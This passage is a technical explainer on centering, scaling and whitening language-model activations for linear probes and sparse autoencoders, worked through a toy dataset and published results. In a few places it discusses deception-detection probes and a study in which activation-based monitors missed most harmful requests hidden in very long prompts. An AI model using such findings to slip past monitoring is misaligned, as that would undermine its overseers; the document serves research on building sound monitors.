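where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. To estimate it, one centers each class on its own mean and pools the results, so that Σ contains only the spread within classes and not the gap between them. This probe is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. It is equivalent to whitening the data with Σ and then taking the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

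| Probe on the toy data | Weights in the original coordinates | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1.41, 2, 0) | 61% |
| Difference of means after standardization | (0.057, 1, 0) | 83% |
| Covariance-corrected | (0.057, 2, 0) | 84% |
| Ideal | (0, 1, 0) | 84% |

With a midpoint threshold, the corrected probe makes the same predictions after a shift or any invertible linear map of the activations, so it doesn't need centering, standardization or whitening. However, it requires an estimate of Σ, which has more than 8 million distinct entries for activations with 4,096 coordinates. With 25 examples per class, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because 50 examples vary in at most 48 directions around their class means.

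Slightly more examples than coordinates is not enough either. For Gaussian data with N examples and d coordinates, both large, using the estimated Σ multiplies the separation between the classes by about √(1 − d/N). If the true Σ would give 84% accuracy, the estimated Σ with 4,096 coordinates gives about 66% with 5,000 examples, 76% with 8,192 and 83% with 41,000. Errors in the class means lower accuracy further.

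A common compromise is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

This matrix has an inverse whenever λ is above zero. Setting λ = 0 gives the fully corrected probe, and as λ grows the direction approaches the plain difference of means. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, gives exactly this direction if it has a free intercept. The logistic regression direction also approaches the difference of means when the penalty is very strong.

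### Penalties depend on scale

In that formula, λ is added to variances, so whether a given λ is large depends on the units of the activations. With the same class means as before, the toy data give these accuracies:

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 25 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 61% |

Dividing every activation by 100, a form of scalar normalization, reduces all variances by a factor of 10,000. A penalty of λ = 1 then has the effect that λ = 10,000 had before, and accuracy drops from 83% to 61%. Scalar normalization preserves all angles and doesn't harm an unpenalized probe, but a penalized probe needs a new value of λ.

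Researchers usually search for a suitable penalty strength. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trains logistic regression on the last token of honest and deceptive responses, and chooses C, the inverse of the penalty strength, from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 by cross-validation. Dividing the activations by k has the same effect as dividing C by k², so this 1,000-fold range in C corresponds to only about a 32-fold range in activation scale. If raw activations grow a lot from early to late layers, the same four values could make the penalty too weak at one end of the network and too strong at the other. Standardizing each layer makes the values of C comparable between layers.

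Standardization matters even more when a method selects directions by their size. The same study also trains probes on the top principal components. On the toy data, the top component is the large coordinate, so a probe on that component alone would perform at chance. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the sparse autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the classes, which favours latents with large values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead selects latents by the mutual information between the class and whether the latent is active, so their scale doesn't affect the selection.

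A weak penalty can make outliers almost irrelevant. Li and Subramani used ridge regression in 25 models to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, or base word. They added λ = 0.01 to sums over the training words rather than averages. With 10,000 training words, a coordinate with a typical value of 0.4 has a sum of squares of 1,600, so the penalty matters only in directions with almost no variation.

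Their results show no sign that outliers prevent a probe from working. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, where activations reach about 8,000, the accuracy for inflection was 0.959, compared with 0.974 in Llama-3-8B, where activations are far smaller. For lexemes, the two versions of Pythia-6.9B had the highest accuracy of the English models at that depth, 0.865 and 0.872, even though one principal component explains most of the variance in Pythia-6.9B's middle layer.

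Li and Subramani's formula has no intercept, but a large offset in the data can replace one. In the toy data, a weight of 0.005 on the large coordinate adds an average of 0.5 to each prediction, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. An optimized probe can learn such a weight, but a difference-of-means probe cannot. Centering such data without adding an intercept could make the probe predict common classes too rarely, because it removes this substitute and forces the average prediction for every class to zero.

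### Does standardization change published results?

Most probing work has used raw activations, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). That study instead standardizes activations using the mean and standard deviation of the training set. It still tries learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy.

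*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) compares raw and standardized inputs to the final linear classifier for two networks that encode EEG recordings of brain activity, BIOT and CBraMod. With the same random seeds, standardizing the inputs changed the conclusion in 6 of 9 comparisons for BIOT but only 1 of 9 for CBraMod. In one data set, two ways of adapting a network differed consistently with raw inputs but not with standardized inputs. Language models may behave differently, but a comparison that depends on a small difference between probes is worth repeating with both kinds of input.

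### Single outlier coordinates as classifiers

In the toy data, the large coordinate is unrelated to the class, so deleting it loses nothing. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found that this is not always true of real models. They fine-tuned eight models on five classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or whether two questions mean the same thing. They then looked for outlier coordinates, which they defined as those with at least five times the average variance.

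For each task, they classified sentences by applying a threshold to the single coordinate with the highest variance. They estimated that coordinate's mean from 500 training sentences, tried thresholds up to 50 units either side of the mean in steps of 0.5, kept the one with the best training accuracy and tested it on validation data. They later repeated the search for every coordinate. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks.

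| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |

In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates did almost as well as the full model. In RoBERTa, the highest-variance coordinate lost 17 percentage points, but another coordinate lost less than one. The best coordinate usually had high variance. In six of the eight models, its variance was on average at or above the 85th percentile.

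Two details of the method may exaggerate this pattern. The last column gives the maximum over hundreds of coordinates, which favours coordinates that score well by chance. The thresholds were also 0.5 apart for every coordinate, whatever its scale. This spacing is very fine for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 60, as in fine-tuned GPT-2, but when the standard deviation is 0.5, only a few of the thresholds fall within the data.

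The models had also been fine-tuned on the tasks used in the test. In GPT-2, the average variance of the top outlier coordinate rose from 619 to 3,512 during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have put the class information there. The result shows that deleting high-variance coordinates before training a probe can remove the strongest evidence of the class, but it doesn't show that outlier coordinates in a pretrained model contain information about these tasks. Standardization is safer because it keeps every coordinate, and training then sets the weight on each one.

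### One mean for all data, or one per data set

When a probe has a free intercept, the choice of mean for centering matters only if the training data come from several sources.

Suppose we pool two toy data sets of equal size. In the first, the large coordinate averages 100 and 90% of examples belong to class A. In the second, it averages 110 and 10% belong to class A. In the pooled data, the large coordinate averages 101 in class A and 109 in class B, so the difference of means is (−8, 2, 0). This direction mostly distinguishes the data sets, and its cosine similarity with the class direction is only 0.24. Subtracting one global mean doesn't change this difference.

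Subtracting each data set's own mean changes the difference of means to (0, 0.72, 0), which is shorter but points exactly in the right direction. However, zero is now the wrong threshold. In the first data set, the class coordinate averages 0.8, so centering moves class A from 1 to 0.2 and class B from −1 to −1.8. Many class A examples are then classified as class B, and accuracy is 62% instead of 84%. One can therefore use the separately centered data to find the weights, then use the class averages in each data set to set the threshold.

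If both classes are equally common in every data set, centering each data set separately doesn't change the difference between the class means. It still changes the covariance, because it removes the variation between data sets. If all the examples of class A come from one data set and all those of class B from another, separate centering removes the whole difference between the class means. Without separate centering, a probe can succeed just by recognizing the data set, and no other choice of mean can fix this problem.

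Marks and Tegmark used several data sets of true and false statements, each with its own topic and sentence template. For their plots of principal components, they subtracted each data set's mean separately. For the probes, they report only that they always centered the data and used no intercept. If they used separate means for the probes too, a threshold of zero would put roughly half of each data set in each class. That would suit most of their data sets, which contain about as many true statements as false ones.

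They applied the same idea explicitly to a baseline in which they asked the model directly whether a statement was true. They set the threshold on its answers so that half of the statements counted as true, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

### Paired statements and answer templates

Some methods search for a truth direction without labels, and the choice of mean can determine which direction they find. Marks and Tegmark tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues. CCS takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and finds a direction along which the two members of each pair are far apart. In one version, Marks and Tegmark paired statements that a city is in some country with their negations.

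The two members of every pair differ both in truth and in the presence of "not". Suppose that in the toy data the class coordinate represents truth, and "not" adds 20 to the noise coordinate. The members then differ by 2 in the class coordinate and by 20 in the noise coordinate, so the easiest direction to find is the one for "not". Centering the plain and negated statements separately removes the 20 and leaves the difference in truth. Similarly, when each question appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", each answer template needs its own mean.

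Subtracting a single mean from all the statements would not help, because it shifts both members of a pair equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Subtracting a separate mean for each template removes only the constant part of the template's effect. If "not" changes activations more in some sentences than in others, that variation remains.

Subtracting separate means also cannot distinguish truth from other properties that vary with it. Marks and Tegmark say that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". A direction for common belief would also put the members of each pair far apart, and centering by template would not remove it. Supervised probes have the same problem, but a researcher can add commonly believed falsehoods to the training data and label them false. This correction isn't available for a method without labels.

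### Transfer to new data

A probe that works on one data set can fail on another because the offset has changed. The standardized difference-of-means probe, for example, has weights (0.057, 1, 0). If the large coordinate averages 60 instead of 100 in new text, every score falls by 2.3, which is more than the gap of 2 between the class averages. The probe then puts almost everything in class B, and its accuracy drops from 83% to 56%.

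The direction is as good as before, with an AUROC of 0.91 on both data sets, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. Reporting only AUROC therefore hides this kind of failure. Kantamneni and colleagues used AUROC to test probes on altered data, for example after translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also uses it as the main measure to test probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate speech and poetry. These tests show whether the ranking holds up under a shift, but anyone who sets off an alarm at a fixed score also needs the error rates at that score.

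Centering the new data on its own mean would bring accuracy back to 83% if the classes are equally common in that data. If 90% of the new examples belong to class A, accuracy would be only 61%, for the same reason as before. When the class frequencies are unknown, it is safer to set the threshold using a few labelled examples from the new source.

A shift can also change the direction that separates the classes, and centering cannot correct that. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements is nearly opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A probe trained on only one form would score false statements of the other form above true ones, whatever its intercept. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions align. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other data sets, presumably because features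 that point in opposite directions in the two halves cancel.

For the same reason, Marks and Tegmark used the covariance correction only when the test data came from the same data set as the training data. The correction reduces the noise of one data set, and another may have a different covariance. On other data sets they used the plain difference of means, which did worse than logistic regression and CCS in LLaMA-2-7B but about as well in the two larger models.

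Training a second probe on the new data can show why the first one failed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) does this for one of its lie-detection methods, which asks the model afterwards whether it was deceptive. The paper splits each evaluation set in half, trains a new logistic regression on one half and tests it on the other. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the new data contains the information, but the old weights or threshold are wrong for it. If only the threshold is wrong, the old probe will still have a high AUROC.

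A new mean or threshold would not fix the shift from short to long prompts in the Gemini results. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones; the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. With a threshold chosen on separate validation data, the linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. A harmful request of 100 tokens is about 1/9,000 of a prompt that long, so it barely changes the average.

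Another version averaged the scores over recent tokens only and took the highest average. It missed 2% of the long attacks, but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The information was still present at individual tokens, but combining thousands of scores into one was difficult.

### Leaks through the mean

Preprocessing can make a probe look better than it is by passing information from the test data into training. It is best to compute the mean from the training activations alone, because including test activations makes the result for one test example depend on the others. Including them uses no labels, however, and hardly changes the mean in large data sets.

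Centering a test set on its own mean reveals more. If the test set is half positive by design, the mean tells the probe where to put the threshold. Results obtained this way don't apply to a monitor that receives one prompt at a time, of which perhaps one in a million is harmful. The monitor has to use a stored mean. With μᵢ and σᵢ from the training set, the entire standardization can be folded into the probe:

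s = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ)xᵢ + (b − Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ)

The sums run over coordinates. The resulting probe takes raw activations directly, so there is no separate preprocessing step to apply inconsistently. The stored values should come from the same kind of token that the probe will read, because a mean over all positions may not suit a probe that reads the last token.

Labels cause the most serious leak. Suppose 4,096 coordinates contain only independent noise of variance 1, and we assign 100 examples to each class at random. If we compute the class means from all 200 examples, each example contributes one hundredth of itself to its own class mean. Its score along the difference of means therefore includes its squared length divided by 100. This term has a magnitude of about 41 and is positive for one class and negative for the other. The other examples add random variation with a standard deviation of only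 about 9, so the probe will classify nearly all 200 examples correctly, even though it would be right only half the time on new examples.

The same thing happens, less visibly, when someone uses the test labels to select coordinates or estimate Σ before splitting the data. The remedy is to split first and repeat every step within each training set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* follows this procedure, using five-fold cross-validation to choose the penalty and repeating feature selection and standardization on each training fold. It also removes duplicate texts, including test texts that appear in the training data. As in the split-half check for steering vectors, both members of a pair should stay on the same side of the split.

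## Preparing activations for a sparse autoencoder

A linear probe with an intercept can often work on raw activations, because training has to find only one direction and one threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reconstruct the whole activation, so the activations' offset and a few extreme tokens can affect which latents it learns. The scale of the activations can also affect this, because the training loss usually adds the squared error to a penalty on active latents, and rescaling the activations changes the two terms by different factors.

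### The bias before the encoder

The SAE in the first section subtracts its decoder bias d before encoding:

h = ReLU(E(x − d) + e) and x̂ = Dh + d

Other SAEs encode the activation as it is:

h = ReLU(Ex + e′) and x̂ = Dh + d

The two are the same function when e′ = e − Ed. For example, suppose d is (100, 0, 0) and one latent has encoder direction (0.05, 1, 0) and encoder bias −0.5. For the token (104, 2, −1), the first version gives 0.05 × 4 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.7. Without the subtraction, an encoder bias of −5.5 gives 0.05 × 104 + 2 − 5.5, which is also 1.7.

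Researchers call the subtracted vector a pre-encoder bias. It doesn't change what an SAE can represent, as long as the encoder has a bias of its own. That condition matters for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained such SAEs at OpenAI with the encoder

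h = TopK(E(x − d))

Here d is the only bias in the encoder. Without it, a toy latent whose encoder direction has a component of 0.1 along the large coordinate would score 10 from the offset alone, compared with a class signal of 1. The same few latents would score highest on nearly every token.

Subtracting a vector d from the encoder's input changes how the autoencoder trains, even when it doesn't change which functions the autoencoder can represent. If the encoder receives raw activations, its weights and bias interact in the same way that slows the training of a probe's intercept. Subtracting a d close to the mean activation removes most of this interaction.

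*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a pre-encoder bias in SAEs for a one-layer transformer. The SAEs were trained on the 512 values inside the transformer's feed-forward block rather than on the residual stream. These values come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative, and every neuron that is ever active has a positive mean. In tests on artificial data with a constant added, the SAEs failed unless they had a learned bias at both the input and the output. The researchers tied the two biases together, so that the SAE subtracts a vector from its input and adds the same vector to its output. They describe the evidence for this and their other design choices as anecdotal, because they did not test each one separately.

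A pre-encoder bias can have a side effect when many activations are zero. In some of those SAEs, a large group of latents fired on only about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that the rarely active latents had nearly the same encoder direction. A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread connects this to the pre-encoder bias. If a neuron's activation is almost always zero, subtracting d turns it into a nearly constant nonzero input. A weight on that input can lower a latent's score on nearly every token, just as a negative encoder bias would. Latents that never became useful could all have acquired the same weights this way. Residual-stream activations are rarely exactly zero, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

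### Initial values of the biases

When no latents are active, an SAE outputs its decoder bias. On the toy data, the mean squared error of this output is 10,028 if the bias is zero and 28, the lowest possible for a constant output, if the bias is the data-set mean.

The best final value for the bias may differ from the mean, because latents can only add to the bias. Suppose a feature adds 10 in some direction on 10% of tokens. The mean in that direction is 1, but the best bias is 0, with a latent that adds 10 when the feature is present. If the offset is large, starting at the mean is still much better than starting at zero, because training only has to correct the difference between the mean and the best value.

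Bricken and colleagues initialized the bias to the geometric median. In the one-dimensional example above, the median is 0, the correct value. In thousands of dimensions, however, ordinary tokens tend to lie at similar distances from the centre, so the geometric median nearly coincides with the mean. The practical advantage of the geometric median is that extremely long activations barely move it.

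Later recipes, including Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, start both biases at zero. Whether this does harm depends on how far Adam can move the decoder bias during training, since each step can change a coordinate by roughly the learning rate. *Gemma Scope* scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1, so no coordinate of the mean can exceed 1. At its learning rate of 0.00007, the bias can cover that distance in about 14,000 steps, and even the shortest runs had almost a million.

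With the default settings in Anthropic's 2024 recipe, a parameter can move by only about 9 in total, because training runs for 200,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, which falls to zero over the last fifth. Anthropic scales activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates, so the average length is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. If the offset is spread evenly, each coordinate of the mean is at most about 1, and the bias can reach it in 20,000 steps. But an outlier coordinate that accounts for half the mean squared length would have a mean of about 45. The bias could not reach that value, so latents would have to supply the rest. Anthropic adjusts the learning rate to the size of the run, so this problem may not arise in practice.

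If the encoder bias starts at zero and nothing removes the offset, every latent's score initially includes a constant. For random encoder directions in the toy data, that constant is typically 19 times as large as the variation between tokens, so about half of the latents are active on nearly every token at first, and the other half on almost none. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the anisotropy is 0.885, the constant would be about 2.8 times as large as the variation after per-token normalization.

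A later recipe, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), avoids this by using a sample of the data to set each latent's initial encoder bias, so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start of training. Anthropic considers this important for preventing dead latents, which never activate. Setting the biases this way also cancels the offset in the encoder, although the decoder bias still starts at zero.

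Some methods also initialize latents from individual activations. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset each dead latent by choosing an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, scaling it to length 1 and using it as the new decoder direction. In their published steps, they do not mention subtracting a bias from the input first. On the toy data, latents reset without that subtraction would all point almost exactly along the offset.

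### Published recipes

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's newer collection for the Gemma 3 models, which keeps the scaling and biases of the first. Some of its SAE variants read several layers at once, and for these the researchers scale each layer separately so that the layers with the longest activations don't dominate the total error. If activations are ten times longer in one layer than in another, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much squared error there.

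Two recent studies outside language modelling center activations before training SAEs on them. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used activations from a network that classifies photographs of aircraft. Sharma subtracted the mean of the training activations from the training, validation and test data, so that latents would describe variation around the average rather than the average itself. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, centered and normalized the activations of robot-control models before training TopK SAEs.

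Mai and colleagues' equations contain no biases. Centering makes this possible, but it does not fully replace a decoder bias. In the earlier example of a feature that adds 10 on 10% of tokens, the centered activation is −1 in that direction whenever the feature is absent. A decoder bias could supply the −1. Without one, the SAE must either use a latent on the 90% of tokens where the feature is absent or leave the −1 out of its reconstruction.

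| Recipe | Preparation of the activations | Pre-encoder bias | Control of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | none described | yes | penalty on the sum of latents |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | one constant, average length √n | no | penalty on the sum, weighted by decoder length |
| Gao and colleagues | coordinate mean subtracted, then length 1 per token | yes | k largest latents |
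| Lieberum and colleagues | one constant, mean squared length 1 | during training | penalty on the number of active latents |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | one constant, average length √n | no | penalty that levels off for large latents |
| McDougall and colleagues | one constant, mean squared length 1 | during training | penalty for missing a target number |
| Sharma | data-set mean subtracted | no | penalty on the average latent |
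| Mai and colleagues | centered and normalized | no | k largest latents |

None of the six language-model recipes subtracts the data-set mean beforehand. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean across the coordinates of each token's activation vector, then divide the vector by its length. Apart from a constant factor, this is LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift. It discards only information that a model with LayerNorm already discards at the input to each block, but it leaves the offset shared across tokens for the SAE's bias to remove.

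### Scale and the sparsity penalty

To see how scaling affects a penalty, take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and suppose the activation has a component s along that direction. If the latent takes the value a, the loss with a penalty on the sum of latents (an L1 penalty) is

(s − a)² + λa

This is smallest at a = s − λ/2. The latent therefore underestimates the component by λ/2, or stays at zero if s is less than λ/2. With a penalty on the number of active latents (an L0 penalty), an active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its value, so using it lowers the loss only if s² is greater than λ.

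Dividing all activations by c divides s by c. Keeping the same balance then requires dividing λ by c for an L1 penalty and by c² for an L0 penalty. Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and parts of the model. Putting the activations from each layer and part on a common scale lets them reuse other settings that depend on units, such as the initial thresholds below which latents stay at zero. A TopK SAE has no penalty, so dividing by one constant does not change which solution is best.

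The length includes the offset, so scaling the raw toy data to a mean squared length of 1 shrinks the class signal from 1 to 0.01. If we center first, the signal is 0.19. For a latent to represent the class signal under an L1 penalty, λ must be below 0.38 with centering and below 0.02 without it. Under an L0 penalty, the limits are 0.036 with centering and 0.0001 without. Two layers with the same variation but different offsets therefore need different values of λ, even after scaling to the same length.

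This weakens the main reason for scaling, which is to make one value of λ suitable for many models and layers. Researchers can still train a good SAE, because they normally try several values. Anthropic's 2024 results show that λ transfers only approximately. All of these SAEs had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps.

| λ | Active latents, one-layer model, feed-forward | Active latents, four-layer model, feed-forward | Active latents, four-layer model, residual stream |
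|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 264 | 82 |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 9 |

At the same λ, the number of active latents differs by a factor of two to three. Different offsets and the structure of the activations may both contribute to this, and the results do not separate their effects. McDougall and colleagues avoid much of the problem by penalizing the squared distance from a target number of active latents, so that training adjusts the sparsity.

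Other details change the meaning of λ. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 coordinates but sum the penalty over latents. Summing the error instead would require a λ 512 times as large. They also fix every decoder direction at length 1. Without such a constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their decoder directions to compensate. Anthropic's 2024 recipe allows any length but multiplies each latent by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

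### Extremely long tokens

Squared error gives most weight to the longest activations. Massive activations, which many models use as constants on the first token or on delimiters, can therefore dominate SAE training. In the toy data, one token in 128 is a first token with the activation (100, 0, 2000). If an SAE reconstructs the value 2,000 with a 1% error, the squared error is 400, or 3.1 when averaged over all tokens. Ignoring the class coordinate on every ordinary token would add only 2 to this average.

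The effect in a real model depends on the sequence length. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest massive activation has a magnitude of about 1,278. If the other 5,119 coordinates had a root mean square of 0.4, the magnitude of a typical entry, that one value on the first token would account for about a third of the mean squared length of the activation vectors in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 94% in sequences of 128 tokens.

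The next table shows how different preparations deal with these tokens in the toy data. Only the last column includes first tokens.

| Preparation | Class signal | Offset share | First tokens' share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| One constant | 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Length 1 per token | 0.01 | 99.97% | 98% |
| Centering, then one constant | 0.19 | 0 | 99.9% |
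| Whitening | 0.71 | 0 | 33% |

Per-token normalization scales every activation to length 1, but first tokens still account for 98% of the variance. Ordinary tokens all point almost exactly along the offset, so they differ from each other far less than they differ from a first token, which points elsewhere. Per-token normalization would help much more in a model with a smaller offset. Whitening reduces the first tokens' share of the variance to a third. However, the first tokens give the noise coordinate a standard deviation of 176, so after whitening it varies by only 0.006 on ordinary tokens, and a real feature in that coordinate would almost disappear from the encoder's input.

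Leaving out the tokens with very long activation vectors is more effective. Lieberum and colleagues collect no activations from start-of-text tokens, end-of-text tokens or the padding that fills out short sequences. They also exclude these tokens when they average their evaluation results. This works for models that have massive activations on a start token. It would miss massive activations on the first word in GPT-2, which normally has no start token, and on delimiters in some other models.

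A cutoff on activation length would also catch these. In the toy data, a cutoff of ten times the median separates the first tokens from all the others. It is best to filter before computing the scaling constant, because including first tokens raises the constant for the toy data from 100 to 203, which halves the class signal again.

An SAE trained on filtered tokens may reconstruct the activations at the excluded tokens very badly. If a researcher runs the model with reconstructions in place of the original activations, and the SAE has lost the massive activations, the model could fail as LLaMA2 did when researchers set them to zero. It is safer to keep the original activations at the excluded tokens.

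### Absorbing the preparation into the weights

After training, one can often change the SAE's weights so that it accepts raw activations. Suppose the training inputs were x/c. For a ReLU SAE without a pre-encoder bias, the steps are to encode x/c, decode, and multiply the result by c. Because ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z) for any positive c, the same reconstruction comes from

h = ReLU(Ex + ce) and x̂ = Dh + cd

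The encoder and decoder matrices stay the same, but the biases change. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the others to zero, so its thresholds also need multiplying by c. Lieberum and colleagues rescale their published SAEs in this general way and also absorb the pre-encoder bias, so users don't have to prepare the activations.

Centering can also be absorbed into the SAE's parameters. If the training inputs were x − μ, replacing e with e − Eμ and d with d + μ gives an equivalent SAE for raw activations. Absorbing whitening requires changes to both matrices. Per-token normalization cannot be absorbed, because the divisor differs from token to token. Putting a reconstruction back into the model therefore requires storing the length of each token's activation, and its coordinate mean if that was subtracted, and restoring them afterwards, so the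 SAE never has to represent them.

If an SAE already contains the correction, applying it again to the inputs can silently turn latents off. The latent at the start of this section had an encoder bias of −5.5 for raw activations and a value of 1.7 on the token (104, 2, −1). If a user centers the token to (4, 2, −1) first, the score is 0.2 + 2 − 5.5 = −3.3, and the latent is inactive. A quick check is to compare the reconstruction error on ordinary text with the published figure.

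### Whitening

Whitening goes further than the recipes above by removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance. It has long been standard in sparse coding, the older field from which SAEs developed. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Before training, they estimated a mean and covariance from 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma. They subtracted the mean, rotated the activations onto their principal components and divided each component by its standard deviation, adding a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

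The SAE encodes, decodes and applies the sparsity penalty in the whitened space. But Sarawatula and Klindt reverse the whitening before computing the squared error, so the error is in the original units. On the toy data, an error of one standard deviation would still add 25 to the squared error if it were in the large coordinate and 2 if it were in the class coordinate.

They trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on 500 million tokens each. The ReLU SAEs used three penalty strengths and the TopK SAEs kept 80 or 160 latents. This gives 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs, and the members of a pair saw the same data in the same order, with and without whitening. The researchers evaluated them with five scores from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs:

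- *Cross-entropy score:* how well the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations.
- *Explained variance:* how much of the variance the reconstructions preserve.
- *Sparse probing:* the accuracy of probes that use a single latent, over 35 classification tasks.
- *Spurious correlation removal:* whether removing 20 latents makes a classifier ignore a confounding attribute, such as gender in a test about professions.
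- *Targeted probe perturbation:* whether removing 20 latents tied to one class harms the probe for that class but not the others.

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
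| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening raised sparse probing accuracy by about 7% in both types of SAE and lowered explained variance by about 5%. The last two scores, which measure how well latents separate different concepts, rose by 54% and 372% in the ReLU SAEs, but their small changes in the TopK SAEs were not statistically significant. The 372% increase partly reflects a low starting score of 0.021. On both scores, the whitened ReLU SAEs remained below the TopK SAEs without whitening.

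Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs benefit more because they can use a varying number of latents to represent a concept. A difference in sparsity could also explain the result. To reproduce one standard deviation of the toy data's large coordinate, a latent needs a value of 5 before whitening and 1 afterwards. The same λ therefore has a different effect in each space, and the whitened and unwhitened ReLU SAEs may have had different numbers of active latents. The result tables do not list these numbers. Comparing the TopK SAEs avoids this problem because their number of active latents was fixed, and for them whitening improved only sparse probing.

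The study also does not separate centering from rescaling, because every whitened SAE received centered activations and no other SAE did. Centering alone can't change what an SAE with both biases can represent, but it can change training, so part of the gain could come from centering. A two-dimensional simulation supports a role for decorrelation. The researchers mixed two sparse signals, scored about a million pairs of directions, and found that the sparsest solution recovered the original signals well after whitening but not before. But the simulation leaves out most of what makes SAEs hard to train, such as having many more latents than coordinates. Training additional SAEs on activations that are only centered, and on activations that are centered and standardized, would show which step matters.

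Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction gets worse because whitening gives noisy directions the same importance as informative ones. Whitening can do this to the encoder's input, but not to the squared error, which is still computed in the original units. Estimating the covariance also adds some noise. With 32,768 independent Gaussian samples in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, new activations would have variances between about 0.6 and 1.9 after whitening, instead of all being 1. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real spread is probably wider.

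The results cover one middle layer in each of two small models. They are a good reason to try whitening if a project depends on finding a single latent for a concept, but the lower cross-entropy score is a reason not to use it if the project runs the model on reconstructions.

### The baseline for explained variance

The usual measure of reconstruction quality compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always predicting the mean:

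explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

Some calculations use E‖x‖² in the denominator instead, which compares the SAE with an output of zero. With a large offset, this gives almost any SAE a high score. An SAE that outputs (100, 0, 0) for every toy token scores 99.7% against zero but 0% against the mean, and 0% is correct because the output doesn't depend on the input.

The offset share converts one measure into the other:

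unexplained share against the mean = unexplained share against zero / (1 − offset share)

In the toy data, an SAE that scores 99.9% against a zero baseline leaves 0.1% of the mean squared norm unexplained. Dividing that by 0.0028, the variance's share of the mean squared norm, gives 36%, so the SAE explains only 64% of the variance. Gao and colleagues and both Gemma Scope papers use the mean as their baseline. Sharma reports an explained variance of 0.9978 for centered activations, whose mean is close to zero, so the two baselines nearly coincide.

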